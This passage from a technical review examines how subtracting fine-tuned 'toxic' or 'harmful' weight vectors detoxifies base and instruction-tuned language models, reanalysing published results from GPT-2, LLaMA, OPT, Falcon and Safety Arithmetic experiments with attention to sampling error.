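Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out that unlearning with a single vector is sensitive to the fine-tuning settings and to the scale. One response is to train several copies with different settings and subtract only what they have in common.

*NegMerge* (2024) merges several toxic copies by comparing the signs of their weight changes. If three copies changed a weight by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, the method keeps the changes because their signs agree. If the changes were 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, it sets the merged vector's entry for that weight to zero. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), the method assumes that changes with consistent signs reflect the material to forget and that changes with conflicting signs are less relevant to it. The merged vector altered only 5–10% of the model's weights, and forgetting improved as more copies were merged.

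Using more copies makes it less likely that their signs agree by chance. If the signs were random, two copies would agree on half of all weights, but ten would agree on only about 0.2%. With two or three copies, much of the agreement could be accidental. Training ten copies takes ten times as much compute as training one, but copies left over from a search for good training settings require no extra compute.

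This approach makes the choice of training settings less important, but it doesn't remove λ, because one still has to decide how much of the merged vector to subtract. Task Simplex Arithmetic, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe alongside *NegMerge*, also combines several vectors to make the result more robust. (A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of several points.)

### Scaling each weight separately

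A single λ shrinks or stretches the whole toxic vector uniformly, although some of its entries probably do more harm than others. The more general edit gives every weight its own coefficient:

θ_new,i = θ_i − λ_i τ_i

Suppose toxic training raised two weights by 0.03 each, and the model's performance on ordinary text depends heavily on the second weight but hardly on the first. A uniform λ of 0.5 subtracts 0.015 from both. Using λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.1 subtracts 0.015 from the first and only 0.003 from the second, which should damage that performance less for a similar reduction in toxicity.

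There are too many coefficients to tune by trial and error, 774 million of them, so a formula has to set them. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues, a method called PerTA does this using either gradients or the diagonal of the Fisher information, which is roughly the average squared gradient for each weight. A large value means the model's output is sensitive to that weight. PerTA is meant to prevent over-forgetting, where an edit removes more than it should.

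In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) do without a separately trained copy. They calculate what to subtract by using the model's internal activations on the material to forget, with a penalty for affecting the material to keep. One overall scale still has to be chosen, and they report that accuracy on the material to forget is usually enough to set it. This would simplify choosing how much to subtract, but their main experiments are on image classifiers, with only a preliminary study on Llama-3.2-3B.

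The toxicity results above all come from plain negation with a single λ, except those for Gao and colleagues' filtered version, anti-experts and UniDetox. *NegMerge* reports accuracy on data to forget and data to keep. Zhang, Bai and colleagues discuss Task Simplex Arithmetic and PerTA as general unlearning methods and give no toxicity results for either. Toxicity may be a harder case than forgetting a class of images. Several toxic copies could share weight changes for the style of online comments as well as for the insults, and a vote on signs would not filter out those for style. Training the copies on different toxic corpora, and not just with different settings, might help.

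## How much toxicity falls in base models, and the effect of model size

Published reductions in base models range from nearly all of the toxic output to none of it. Subtraction cut GPT-2 Large's toxic generation rate from 4.8% to 0.8%, near the top of that range. A 2025 test on LLaMA-2-7B, which is about nine times as large, found almost no change. The two tests also used different toxic training text and prompts and subtracted different amounts of the vector, so neither result reliably predicts the reduction in a new model.

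### GPT-2 in three sizes

Ilharco and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, which have 124, 355 and 774 million weights. They sampled 1,000 texts from each model before negation and 1,000 after it, starting every text with the same provocative phrase, and scored the texts with Detoxify.

| Model | Toxic texts per 1,000 | Fall | Fall in standard errors | Average toxicity score | Rise in perplexity |
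|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37 → 25 | 32% | 1.5 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 43 → 18 | 58% | 3.3 | 0.06 → 0.02 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 48 → 8 | 83% | 5.5 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.5 |

These counts are small enough for chance to affect the results. The standard error of a rate p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-2 Small, this is 0.60 percentage points before negation and 0.49 after, which gives a standard error of 0.77 points for the difference. The fall of 1.2 points is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. Two samples from the same unedited model would differ by at least that much about one time in eight, so the fall for GPT-2 Small is not clearly distinguishable from chance, although the falls for Medium and Large are.

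The percentages in the table are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in toxicity is 65% to 92% for GPT-2 Large and 28% to 76% for Medium. For Small, it runs from a fall of 59% to a rise of 11%. The intervals for Small and Large don't overlap, so negation very probably worked better on Large. The evidence is too weak to show whether it worked better on Medium than on Small.

These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling after one opening phrase. Another phrase could produce different rates, although Ilharco and colleagues mention that the other prompts they tried early on gave similar results.

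Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on polite comments (those with a toxicity score below 0.2) left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity from 16.4 to 17.2. Negation did better on both measures, leaving 0.8% of outputs toxic and raising perplexity to 16.9. However, the difference in toxicity, 18 texts in a thousand against 8, is only two standard errors, which is borderline. The comparison also slightly favours negation, because its λ was chosen to stay within a perplexity limit while the polite copy was used at full strength. Moving the weights only part of the way towards the polite copy might have narrowed the perplexity gap.

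### More difficult prompts

Ilharco and colleagues measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts and, separately, on the 1,200 in the dataset's "challenging" subset. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API. They then took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these over all prompts in the set, a measure called expected maximum toxicity.

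Negation lowered this measure on both sets but left a lot of toxicity, especially on the challenging prompts. They published these results as curves rather than a table, so there is no single number to compare with the 0.8%.

Some of the remaining toxicity comes from measuring the worst of 25 outputs. If a prompt leads to a toxic continuation one time in five, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of 25 continuations will be toxic. Cutting the rate to a sixth, as negation did for GPT-2 Large, still leaves a 57% chance. Someone who can retry a provocative prompt will therefore notice much less improvement than the average user.

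### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and (IA)³ on the same model

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 Large experiment and added the two kinds of small module. They also sampled 1,000 texts per model and counted a text as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.8. The values in the last two columns follow from GPT-2 Large's architecture and where each module attaches.

| Toxic copy | Toxic texts per 1,000 after negation | Fall | Average toxicity score | Numbers trained | Weights the edit changes |
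|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 58 | – | 0.10 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 20 | 66% | 0.04 | 774 million | 774 million |
| LoRA | 1 | 98% | 0.01 | 1.5 million | 118 million |
| (IA)³ | 9 | 84% | 0.03 | 0.3 million | 354 million |

The row for full fine-tuning replicates the original experiment, but toxicity fell by 66% instead of 83%. Sampling error alone could explain the difference. Across both experiments, toxic texts fell from 106 in 2,000 to 28 in 2,000, or by 74%. About three quarters is therefore a better estimate than the better-known 83% of how much full-weight negation reduces toxicity in GPT-2 Large on this prompt.

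LoRA clearly does better than full fine-tuning. Its true toxicity rate is less certain to be near zero, since one toxic text in a thousand is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The advantage of (IA)³ over full fine-tuning is borderline, with 9 toxic texts against 20.

Zhang and colleagues guess that the small modules do less harm because they change fewer parameters. If they mean trained parameters, the guess doesn't fit their table. (IA)³ trains about a fifth as many parameters as LoRA, yet it left more toxic texts and raised perplexity by 0.48, compared with 0.23 for LoRA.

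The guess fits the results better if one counts how many of the model's weights change. A LoRA module on the query and value matrices changes every entry of those matrices, which hold about 15% of the weights. An (IA)³ module trains only a few vectors, but by rescaling the keys, values and feed-forward activations it in effect changes about 46% of the weights. By this count, LoRA changes the fewest weights, (IA)³ changes more, and full fine-tuning changes the most, which matches the order of the results.

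Three edits of one model are too few to settle this. LoRA may have done well because it left the feed-forward layers alone, not because it made a smaller change. One test that needs little compute is to subtract only the query and value parts of the fully fine-tuned toxic vector and compare the result with LoRA at the same perplexity. Subtracting a small module can still damage a model, as when LoRA negation raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity by a third.

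### Four larger models

The broadest test of negation on base models is in the UniDetox paper, where Lu and colleagues used it as one of several baselines for their own method. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and three models with about 7 billion: OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. For negation, they fine-tuned a toxic copy of each model on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They compared it with anti-expert decoding, with UniDetox (fine-tuning on detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL) and with three other methods:

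- **LM-Steer** learns a matrix from toxic text and uses it to shift the embedding of each token, which is the vector that represents the token inside the model.
- **Safety prompts** put an instruction before the text. The short one starts "Generate text that is respectful, neutral, and safe", and the long one also lists kinds of content to avoid.
- **Plain GPT-2 text** is a control for UniDetox. It fine-tunes the model on ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL, without any comparison with a toxic copy.

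Lu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each test prompt from ToxiGen. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which Detoxify scored at least one continuation above 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for the four kinds of hate in the training text and the second is for disability, which was left out of that text.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
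|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 53 / 41 | 78 / 82 | 60 / 53 | 58 / 49 |
| Negation | 52 / 38 | 58 / 56 | 52 / 47 | 58 / 47 |
| Anti-expert decoding | 50 / 35 | 62 / 65 | 30 / 25 | 45 / 35 |
| LM-Steer | 44 / 32 | 74 / 78 | 37 / 32 | 47 / 40 |
| Short safety prompt | 58 / 49 | 67 / 67 | 58 / 57 | 60 / 55 |
| Long safety prompt | 63 / 53 | 73 / 74 | 59 / 57 | 58 / 53 |
| Plain GPT-2 text | 48 / 35 | 61 / 59 | 46 / 40 | 57 / 47 |
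| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 46 / 33 | 55 / 56 | 42 / 39 | 55 / 45 |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 40 / 25 | 28 / 17 | 33 / 27 | 29 / 26 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, which typically differed by 1 or 2 points and occasionally by as much as 4. Negation had a substantial effect only on OPT-6.7B, where it beat every method except UniDetox. It helped a little on Falcon-7B, where even fine-tuning on plain GPT-2 text worked better, and hardly at all on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B.

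Judging a model by the worst of 25 outputs is strict, but not strict enough to explain results this weak. A reduction like GPT-2 Large's would cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 by about three quarters, and no result in the negation row comes close to that.

OPT-6.7B was by far the most toxic of the four models to begin with, and it improved the most. This is also surprising because the image experiments suggested that negation works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly.

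### Toxicity towards groups the training text left out

Where negation worked, it worked about as well for disability, the category unseen in fine-tuning, as for the groups seen there. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by 26 percentage points for disability and 20 for the seen groups on OPT-6.7B, and by 6 and 8 points on Falcon-7B. This is direct evidence that the toxic vector at least partly captures hostility towards groups in general, not just hostility towards the specific groups in the fine-tuning data.

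Lu and colleagues got similar results when they rescored the outputs with a second scorer, Perspective API. Negation lowered the share for OPT-6.7B from 68% to 44% for familiar groups and from 67% to 40% for disability. On LLaMA-2-7B, the shares stayed at 42% and 27%. The two scorers differed most on disability for Falcon-7B, where the share fell from 35% to 22% by Perspective API's scores but much less by Detoxify's.

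### Why negation did so poorly

One possible reason is that some of the edits were very weak. Lu and colleagues tried λ from 0.01 to 0.20 and settled on 0.04 for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, 0.09 for Falcon-7B and 0.14 for OPT-6.7B. At these values, the perplexity of the generated text rose by only 2% on GPT-2 XL and 10% on LLaMA-2-7B, the two models that hardly improved, but it rose by 50% on OPT-6.7B and tripled on Falcon-7B.

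A larger λ would probably not have made the method work well, though. Lu and colleagues plotted toxicity against perplexity for the whole range of settings and reported that negation often made perplexity much worse without reducing toxicity by much. Anti-expert decoding raised perplexity by similar amounts (5% on GPT-2 XL, 16% on LLaMA-2-7B, 63% on OPT-6.7B and 169% on Falcon-7B), but it removed far more toxicity from Falcon-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. On Falcon-7B, negation also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 39% to 30%, where guessing gives 25%.

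The test data probably also matters. Much of the toxicity in ToxiGen is implicit, and an edit that removes insults and swearwords may not remove politely worded stereotypes. This would fit the LLaMA-2-7B results in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, where plain negation worked much better on RealToxicityPrompts than on ToxiGen. The GPT-2 Large result may therefore not hold for models whose toxicity is subtler than open abuse.

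### What the other methods add

The safety prompts did little to reduce toxicity in these base models and made GPT-2 XL clearly more toxic. Lu and colleagues suspect that models without instruction training can't interpret such a prompt. A base model only predicts what comes next, so words in the long prompt such as "racist" and "sexist" may make related text more likely. Negation doesn't depend on the model's ability to interpret a request.

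UniDetox with the higher learning rate gave the lowest toxicity rates on every model except Falcon-7B, where anti-expert decoding was slightly better. The distilled text consists of 640 passages of ordinary web prose, on subjects such as a woman who runs a football academy, climate models and a motorcycle trip from San Diego to Santiago. Training on this text moves the weights in roughly the same direction as negation. UniDetox's better results therefore suggest that the direction is good and that negation does worse because it takes a single long step in a straight line, while fine-tuning recalculates the gradient after every small step.

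The control weakens that interpretation, because training OPT-6.7B on plain samples from GPT-2 XL, generated without any comparison with a toxic copy, lowered its toxicity rate from 78% to 61%, nearly as far as negation did. Much of the improvement in OPT-6.7B could therefore come from training on blander text than it would write itself. On LLaMA-2-7B, plain samples did almost nothing, while UniDetox with the higher learning rate halved the toxicity rate, so the comparison with the toxic copy seems to help there.

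UniDetox's strongest results came with less varied text. The ratio of distinct three-word sequences to text length fell from 0.45 to 0.27 on LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.46 to 0.25 on Falcon-7B. Negation left the ratio unchanged at 0.45 and 0.46, even where it failed to make the text less toxic.

Training the four toxic copies for negation and anti-expert decoding took about 23.5 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. UniDetox needed only the toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, which took 2.5 hours, and another 1.9 hours of fine-tuning. LM-Steer needed 2.7 hours in total. The subtraction itself takes almost no time, but on several large models the copies make negation one of the more expensive methods in the comparison. (LoRA modules would reduce this cost, but Lu and colleagues didn't test them.)

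### Do larger models benefit more?

Ilharco and colleagues conclude that negation works better on larger models. In their GPT-2 experiments, toxicity fell by 32%, 58% and 83% as model size increased. Their image experiments show the same pattern. Averaged over eight tasks, negation lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by 50%, 61% and 71% in three CLIP models, while each model kept about 96% of its ImageNet accuracy. However, the first two CLIP models have nearly the same number of weights and differ in how finely they divide an image, so the increase from 50% to 61% reflects a better model rather than added size.

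Size could plausibly help, because a larger model has more room to store different skills in separate directions, which would let one remove more toxicity before damaging anything else. But the GPT-2 comparison doesn't isolate this effect. It fixes the perplexity budget rather than λ, so the three edits may have subtracted quite different fractions of their toxic vectors.

This matters most for GPT-2 Small, whose edit used only about a fifth of the budget at an unpublished λ. If the search stopped because it had reached λ = 1, subtracting the entire toxic vector removed only a third of the toxic outputs, which would be evidence that negation works badly on small models. If it stopped because the next step exceeded the limit, the λ² rule implies that λ was only about 0.1, and a poor result from such a weak edit would not be evidence about the effect of model size.

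The only other comparison within a single model family comes from Gao and colleagues, who subtracted LoRA modules from three OPT models at the same λ. Toxicity fell by the largest percentage in the largest model, but that model's perplexity also rose by far the most. Holding λ fixed therefore has the opposite problem to holding perplexity fixed, since the larger model may simply have received a more drastic edit.

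The trend disappears above a billion weights. In Lu and colleagues' test, negation barely changed GPT-2 XL, the next size up from GPT-2 Large. That test used other training text, other prompts and a very small λ, so it doesn't refute the earlier trend, but it doesn't support extending the trend to larger models either. The three models with about 7 billion weights differ more than one would expect from any effect of size. Negation removed about a quarter of the familiar toxicity in OPT-6.7B, an eighth in Falcon-7B and none in LLaMA-2-7B. These models belong to different families and were trained on different text.

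The claim is therefore plausible for GPT-2, but it hasn't been proven for other models, so a model's large size is not yet a good reason to expect negation to work on it.

### Llama 3, Qwen and other newer models

Tests from 2026 cover newer base models but leave out task-arithmetic negation. Shao and colleagues repeated the UniDetox evaluation on the same four models, using only anti-expert decoding, LM-Steer and UniDetox. Their results for these methods are close to the earlier ones. This may not be a fully independent check, because their perplexity and MMLU figures for anti-expert decoding on GPT-2 XL are identical to Lu and colleagues'.

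Their own method, which fine-tunes a model on a rewritten version of the toxic corpus, lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to between 13% and 18% on all four models for the familiar groups. Perplexity more than doubled on LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Toxicity on this test can therefore fall well below the level that negation reached.

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues varied the size of the model that rewrote the corpus, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They then detoxified GPT-2 XL each time, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are easier to detoxify.

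Wizwand's leaderboard page *Detoxification on OOD* lists April 2026 results for two newer models on unseen kinds of toxicity. UniDetox lowered LLaMA3.1-8B's score from 54 to 39 but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 41 to 40. The page is a secondary source and has no results for negation. If its figures are right, the same method had very different effects on two models of nearly the same size.

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) provide stronger evidence for differences between model families. They located a "toxicity direction" in each of several layers of Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B, then fine-tuned the models so that their activations on toxic text no longer pointed in those directions. They tested the resulting models on the challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, using a different classifier from those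 in the earlier experiments.

Toxicity fell by 6% to 24%, depending on the model. Atil and colleagues also calculated a combined score that is higher for models with low toxicity and high MMLU accuracy. It rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama3.1-8B but only from 0.43 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. All four models have 7 or 8 billion weights, so size can't explain the difference. The effect of negation could easily vary between model families too, and anyone comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another could then mistake a difference in family for an effect of size.

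That problem affects the one 2026 test with a wide range of sizes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, which range from 0.8 to 8 billion weights but all belong to different families. Their method leaves the weights alone and repeatedly adjusts the prompt's embeddings until the continuation scores as less toxic. Negation is also missing from the 13 earlier methods in their overview.

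None of these tests isolates the effect of size on negation in Llama 3, Qwen or any other newer family. A fairly simple experiment could do so by training a toxic copy of each of several sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same text, then measuring toxicity at many values of λ. Comparing the models at the same percentage rise in perplexity, and again at the same fraction of the toxic vector, would show whether both comparisons give the same effect of size.

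Such a test would need more samples than the GPT-2 experiments used. An 80% chance of distinguishing a toxic generation rate of 2% from one of 1% requires about 2,300 texts from each edited model. The texts should come from many different prompts, because thousands of continuations of a single phrase would only measure the response to that phrase more precisely.

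## Subtraction in instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model answers requests, so subtraction has to remove toxic replies rather than toxic continuations. The model may be rude in reply to a harmless question, which is plainly a fault, or it may write an insult because the user asked for one. The best response to such a request is less obvious, since a refusal, a mild reply and a change of subject all get low toxicity scores but aren't equally helpful.

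Subtraction can also weaken these models' ability to follow instructions, a risk that base models don't face. This ability comes from fine-tuning, so it is itself a change to the base model's weights, and subtracting a toxic vector that overlaps with that change will remove some of it. An edited model that ignores requests and rambles about something else may still look polite. Perplexity on Wikipedia text wouldn't reveal the problem, because a base model predicts Wikipedia well without following any instructions. Researchers therefore need to measure helpfulness too.

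### The Alpaca-LoRA experiment

Zhang and colleagues edited Alpaca-LoRA, a LLaMA model with a LoRA module trained to follow instructions. They trained the module further on instructions paired with toxic replies, then used their merge formula to subtract 40% of the resulting change. To test the edit, they had GPT-4 write instructions to match comments from the Civil Comments test set. They chose 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions and had the original and edited models answer them. Detoxify scored the toxicity of the replies, GPT-4 rated their helpfulness from 1 to 10, and people chose the more helpful reply in each pair.

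| Measure | Toxic instructions | Normal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score | 0.321 → 0.158 | 0.008 → 0.008 |
| Toxic replies | 20% → 6% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4's helpfulness rating | 6.85 → 7.13 | 7.87 → 7.63 |
| People preferred the edited model / tie / the original | 36% / 40% / 24% | 27% / 42% / 31% |

The fall from 20 toxic replies to 6 is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the relative reduction is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 87%.

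The "toxic" instructions were often mild. An instruction counted as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.01, a far lower threshold than the one for replies. One was a question about whether it is pathetic to be unable to handle multiple accounts, and another was a request to describe people who express foolish opinions. The results therefore apply to everyday provocation and are little evidence of how the models respond to users who try hard to get abuse from them. The test instructions also came from the same comment collection as the toxic training data, by nearly the same method, so they don't show whether the edit works on other kinds of request.

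The changes in GPT-4's ratings are too small to trust. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of 100 ratings would have a standard error of 0.28, which is as large as the changes.

A few replies could explain the whole rise on toxic instructions, because an increase of 0.28 in the average of 100 ratings is a total of 28 points. When the instruction was to insult someone on the internet, the original model's reply called the user stupid and was rated 1, while the edited model's reply, "Sorry, I can't do that", was rated 10. On the question about multiple accounts, the original model's reply agreed that it was pathetic (rated 3), while the edited model's reply was understanding (rated 9). These two examples would contribute 15 of the 28 points.

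GPT-4 also rated helpfulness in a rather unusual way. The rating prompt listed relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria, yet GPT-4 gave a five-word refusal full marks. One normal instruction asked for a controversial statement about news reporters and their quest for ratings. The original model wrote that reporters care more about ratings than about the truth. The edited model wrote that they increasingly rely on ratings to stay competitive. Although this claim is hardly controversial, GPT-4 rated it slightly higher. Ratings like these could miss a real decline in how well the edited model follows instructions.

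The authors did the human evaluation themselves. They saw each pair of replies in random order, but someone who knows the experiment can often guess which reply came from the detoxified model. Three of them first labelled the same 50 pairs and agreed 78% of the time, counting half credit when only one of two people chose a tie. But two people choosing at random, in the same proportions as the final results, would score about 58% by the same measure.

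On toxic instructions, the evaluators preferred the edited model 36 times and the original 24 times. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The 27 to 31 split on normal instructions is even closer to a tie. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the edit does not sacrifice performance on normal instructions, but the data are also compatible with a modest loss.

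The edit did not change some unkind replies. When asked whether Justin Trudeau is intelligent, both models answered with a flat no. Detoxify gave this reply a toxicity score of 0.023, so it never counted as toxic.

### Refusals without refusal examples

The refusal to insult someone surprised Zhang and colleagues because their instruction data contained nothing like it. The toxic replies were all real comments from news sites, which don't usually include refusals.

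The first-order argument makes this less surprising. The toxic pairs taught the copy to comply with requests for insults, which made every other reply to such requests, including a refusal, less likely. Subtraction reverses that shift. This only requires the original model to have given refusals some probability, which it almost certainly did, since web text contains plenty of people turning down requests. Some of the replies in the original Alpaca data, which an OpenAI model wrote, may also have been refusals.

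Gao and colleagues edited a similar model, and one of their examples supports this explanation. They asked the model for a derogatory description of a politician. Before the edit, it called him smug, arrogant and self-righteous. Afterwards, it apologized and said that, as an AI language model, it could not express itself that way. This wording can't have come from the toxic comments, so the model must have learned it earlier, either from web text or from its instruction training.

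It's unclear how much of the fall in toxicity comes from refusals. Neither group counted them or checked whether the edited models also refuse harmless requests more often. Sorting the 200 replies into answers, refusals and irrelevant text would take an afternoon and would show whether the model's answers are less toxic or it just answers less often.

### Using a vector made on the base model

Developers often train many instruction-tuned models from one base model. If subtracting a toxic vector made on the base model worked for all of them, nobody would need to train a toxic copy of each. Whether it works depends on what the vector contains.

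Suppose that instruction tuning adds a change f to the base weights θ. A toxic copy trained from the base model on instructions with toxic replies has to learn to follow instructions as well as to be toxic. If it learns the same f, plus a toxic part t, its toxic vector is f + t. Subtracting this from the instruction-tuned model gives:

θ + f − λ(f + t) = θ + (1 − λ)f − λt

With λ = 0.5, half of the instruction training is gone, and with λ = 1, all of it is. If the toxic copy starts from the instruction-tuned model instead, as it did for Alpaca-LoRA, the vector is only t and f stays intact. (Two real training runs would never learn exactly the same f, so the loss should be smaller than the formula implies.)

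Gao and colleagues tested this arrangement while evaluating Ethos, their method for filtering a toxic vector before subtracting it. They made their own Alpaca-7B by training a LoRA module for Llama-2-7B on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. They trained a toxic module, also from the base Llama-2-7B, on Zhang and colleagues' toxic pairs. The edited model is the base model plus the Alpaca change minus λ times the toxic change.

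They left plain negation out of the comparison because, they wrote, it "does not apply to this setup". This seems to be because they define negation as subtracting the toxic vector from the pre-trained model, which here is Llama-2-7B before instruction tuning. Even if detoxified, that model couldn't answer the test instructions. But their unfiltered version subtracts the whole toxic vector from the instruction-tuned model, which is plain negation in the usual sense, so its results show how well a vector from the base model transfers to the instruction-tuned one.

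They used the same kind of test as the Alpaca-LoRA experiment, with 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions, and reported the results for all 200 together:

| Model | λ | Perplexity | Average toxicity score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, unedited | – | 5.265 | 0.156 | 10.5% |
| Toxic copy | – | 5.260 | 0.634 | 56.5% |
| Unfiltered subtraction | 0.5 | 5.259 | 0.097 | 6.0% |
| Unfiltered subtraction | 1.0 | 5.273 | 0.107 | 6.0% |
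| Ethos | 0.5 | 5.258 | 0.087 | 5.0% |
| Ethos | 1.0 | 5.269 | 0.094 | 5.5% |

In the best result, toxic replies fell from 21 to 10 out of 200 (10.5% to 5.0%). This drop is about two standard errors, so the effect is probably real. Unfiltered subtraction left 12 toxic replies, a drop of only 1.6 standard errors. The difference of two replies between the methods is no evidence that filtering helps.

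The vector seems to transfer, though perhaps less well than one made on the instruction-tuned model. With a vector made on Alpaca-LoRA itself, toxic replies fell from 10% to 3%, averaged over toxic and normal instructions, and the average toxicity score fell by half. With the transferred vector, toxic replies fell to 6% from almost the same starting rate, and the average score fell by 38%. Chance could explain the difference between 3% and 6%, and the two experiments also used different generations of LLaMA.

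Doubling λ did not further change the number of toxic replies, and the average score rose slightly. Choosing the largest λ that kept perplexity acceptable would therefore not have helped here. Perplexity barely changed in any of the edits, so it could not be used to decide when to stop increasing λ.

According to the formula, λ = 1 should have removed much of the instruction training. Gao and colleagues report that the edited models did about as well as before on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and programming. However, the original Llama-2-7B, which they describe as unable to follow instructions, also did about as well on all five, so those benchmarks can't detect the most important loss, that of the ability to follow instructions. The replies printed in the paper are fluent and mostly on topic, so at least some of that ability survived, but a helpfulness rating like the one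 for Alpaca-LoRA would have been more informative.

It's safer to start the toxic copy from the exact model one plans to edit. If only a base-model vector is available, one could train a second copy of the base model on the same instructions with harmless replies and subtract only the difference between the two copies. The shared part f would mostly cancel. Contrastive weight steering, a more recent method, also uses the difference between two opposite fine-tunes.

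### Models trained to refuse harmful requests

Developers now train most chat models to be polite and to refuse harmful requests, so ordinary toxic output is rare. In Hawkins and colleagues' tests, for example, only 1.1% of Gemma-2B's replies were toxic before further training. A test would need about 4,200 replies each from the original and edited models to have an 80% chance of detecting an edit that halves this rate, so 200 instructions would be far too few.

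Researchers who edit instruction-tuned models usually want to reduce compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware, rather than toxic language. Toxicity scores are little use here because a guide to stealing passwords can be polite, so a person or another language model has to judge each answer. The fine-tuned copy also has to be trained on harmful questions with full answers instead of toxic text. Subtracting the resulting vector should make the model less likely to give such answers.

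In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta trained for safety, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned copies on harmful questions and answers from the NicheHazardQA dataset, then compared plain subtraction, which used the whole vector, with trimmed subtraction, which kept only the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They used λ between 2 and 3, higher than in any of the toxicity experiments.

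The table gives the percentage of requests that got an answer GPT-4 judged harmful. In each cell, the numbers are for the unedited model, plain subtraction and trimmed subtraction, in that order. LlamaMath is a Llama 2 model that other researchers fine-tuned for mathematics.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | LlamaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8 / 21.7 / 12.9 | 61.0 / 63.1 / 39.8 | 56.7 / 36.0 / 20.0 |
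| DangerousQA | 8.5 / 10.5 / 6.0 | 59.0 / 61.0 / 52.0 | 27.0 / 18.5 / 12.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0 / 24.4 / 9.0 | 49.7 / 51.2 / 39.0 | 42.2 / 24.9 / 15.8 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 / 33.3 / 9.6 | 41.1 / 42.8 / 37.8 | 46.5 / 26.7 / 16.1 |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4 / 39.7 / 24.9 | 54.6 / 57.6 / 40.0 | 64.2 / 50.9 / 41.8 |

Plain subtraction clearly produced no useful reduction in the harmful rate of either chat model. The rate rose by 0.4 to 3 points in nine of the ten comparisons, though each increase is small enough to be chance. Subtraction failed even on NicheHazardQA, although the harmful copies were trained on its questions and answers.

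Trimmed subtraction lowered the rate in every case. The largest test, HarmfulQA, has about 1,960 questions, so the fall from 24% to 9% on Llama-2-7B-chat is almost certainly not due to chance.

Subtracting a tenth of the vector works when subtracting the whole vector doesn't, possibly because the many small entries have little to do with harmful answers but together disturb the model enough to weaken its refusals, especially at such a high λ. Another comparison by Hazra and colleagues fits this explanation. As they kept more of the vector, the harmful rate rose from 6% with a tenth of the entries to 7.5% with a fifth and 9% with two fifths, while accuracy on the MMLU exam fell. Keeping only a twentieth gave 8%. These figures match their DangerousQA results for Llama-2-7B-chat. That test has only about 200 questions, so the difference between 6% and 9% is about six answers, which is too small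 to establish that 10% is the best share to keep.

Limiting the subtraction to a few layers may have a similar effect. In a separate experiment, Hazra and colleagues used ROME, which edits a single layer, to insert single new facts into Llama-2-7B-chat. This made the model somewhat more compliant with harmful requests. They then applied the subtraction only to that layer and its two neighbours. Plain subtraction brought the harmful rate below that of the original chat model on all five tests, for example to 11.0% on HarmfulQA. Part of the vector from a safety-trained model can therefore be useful, even though subtracting the whole vector doesn't help.

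Plain subtraction also worked on models that other researchers had fine-tuned for a particular task. It lowered the harmful rate on every test for LlamaMath, for another mathematics model and for a programming model. On AdvBench, the programming model's rate fell from 92% to 60%, slightly further than with the trimmed vector. By the paper's definition, the vector came from the aligned chat model rather than the task-tuned models, so these results are further evidence that a vector can transfer between related models.

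Plain subtraction may have worked on the task-tuned models because fine-tuning on mathematics or code had weakened their safety training. Training the copy on harmful answers weakens it too, so reversing that change could partly restore it. A chat model whose safety training is intact has nothing to restore. This is a guess that nobody tested directly, but it is more plausible than the task-tuned models' higher starting rates, which can't fully explain why subtraction worked on them. On AdvBench, Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 61% and got worse, while LlamaMath started at 57% and improved by 21 points.

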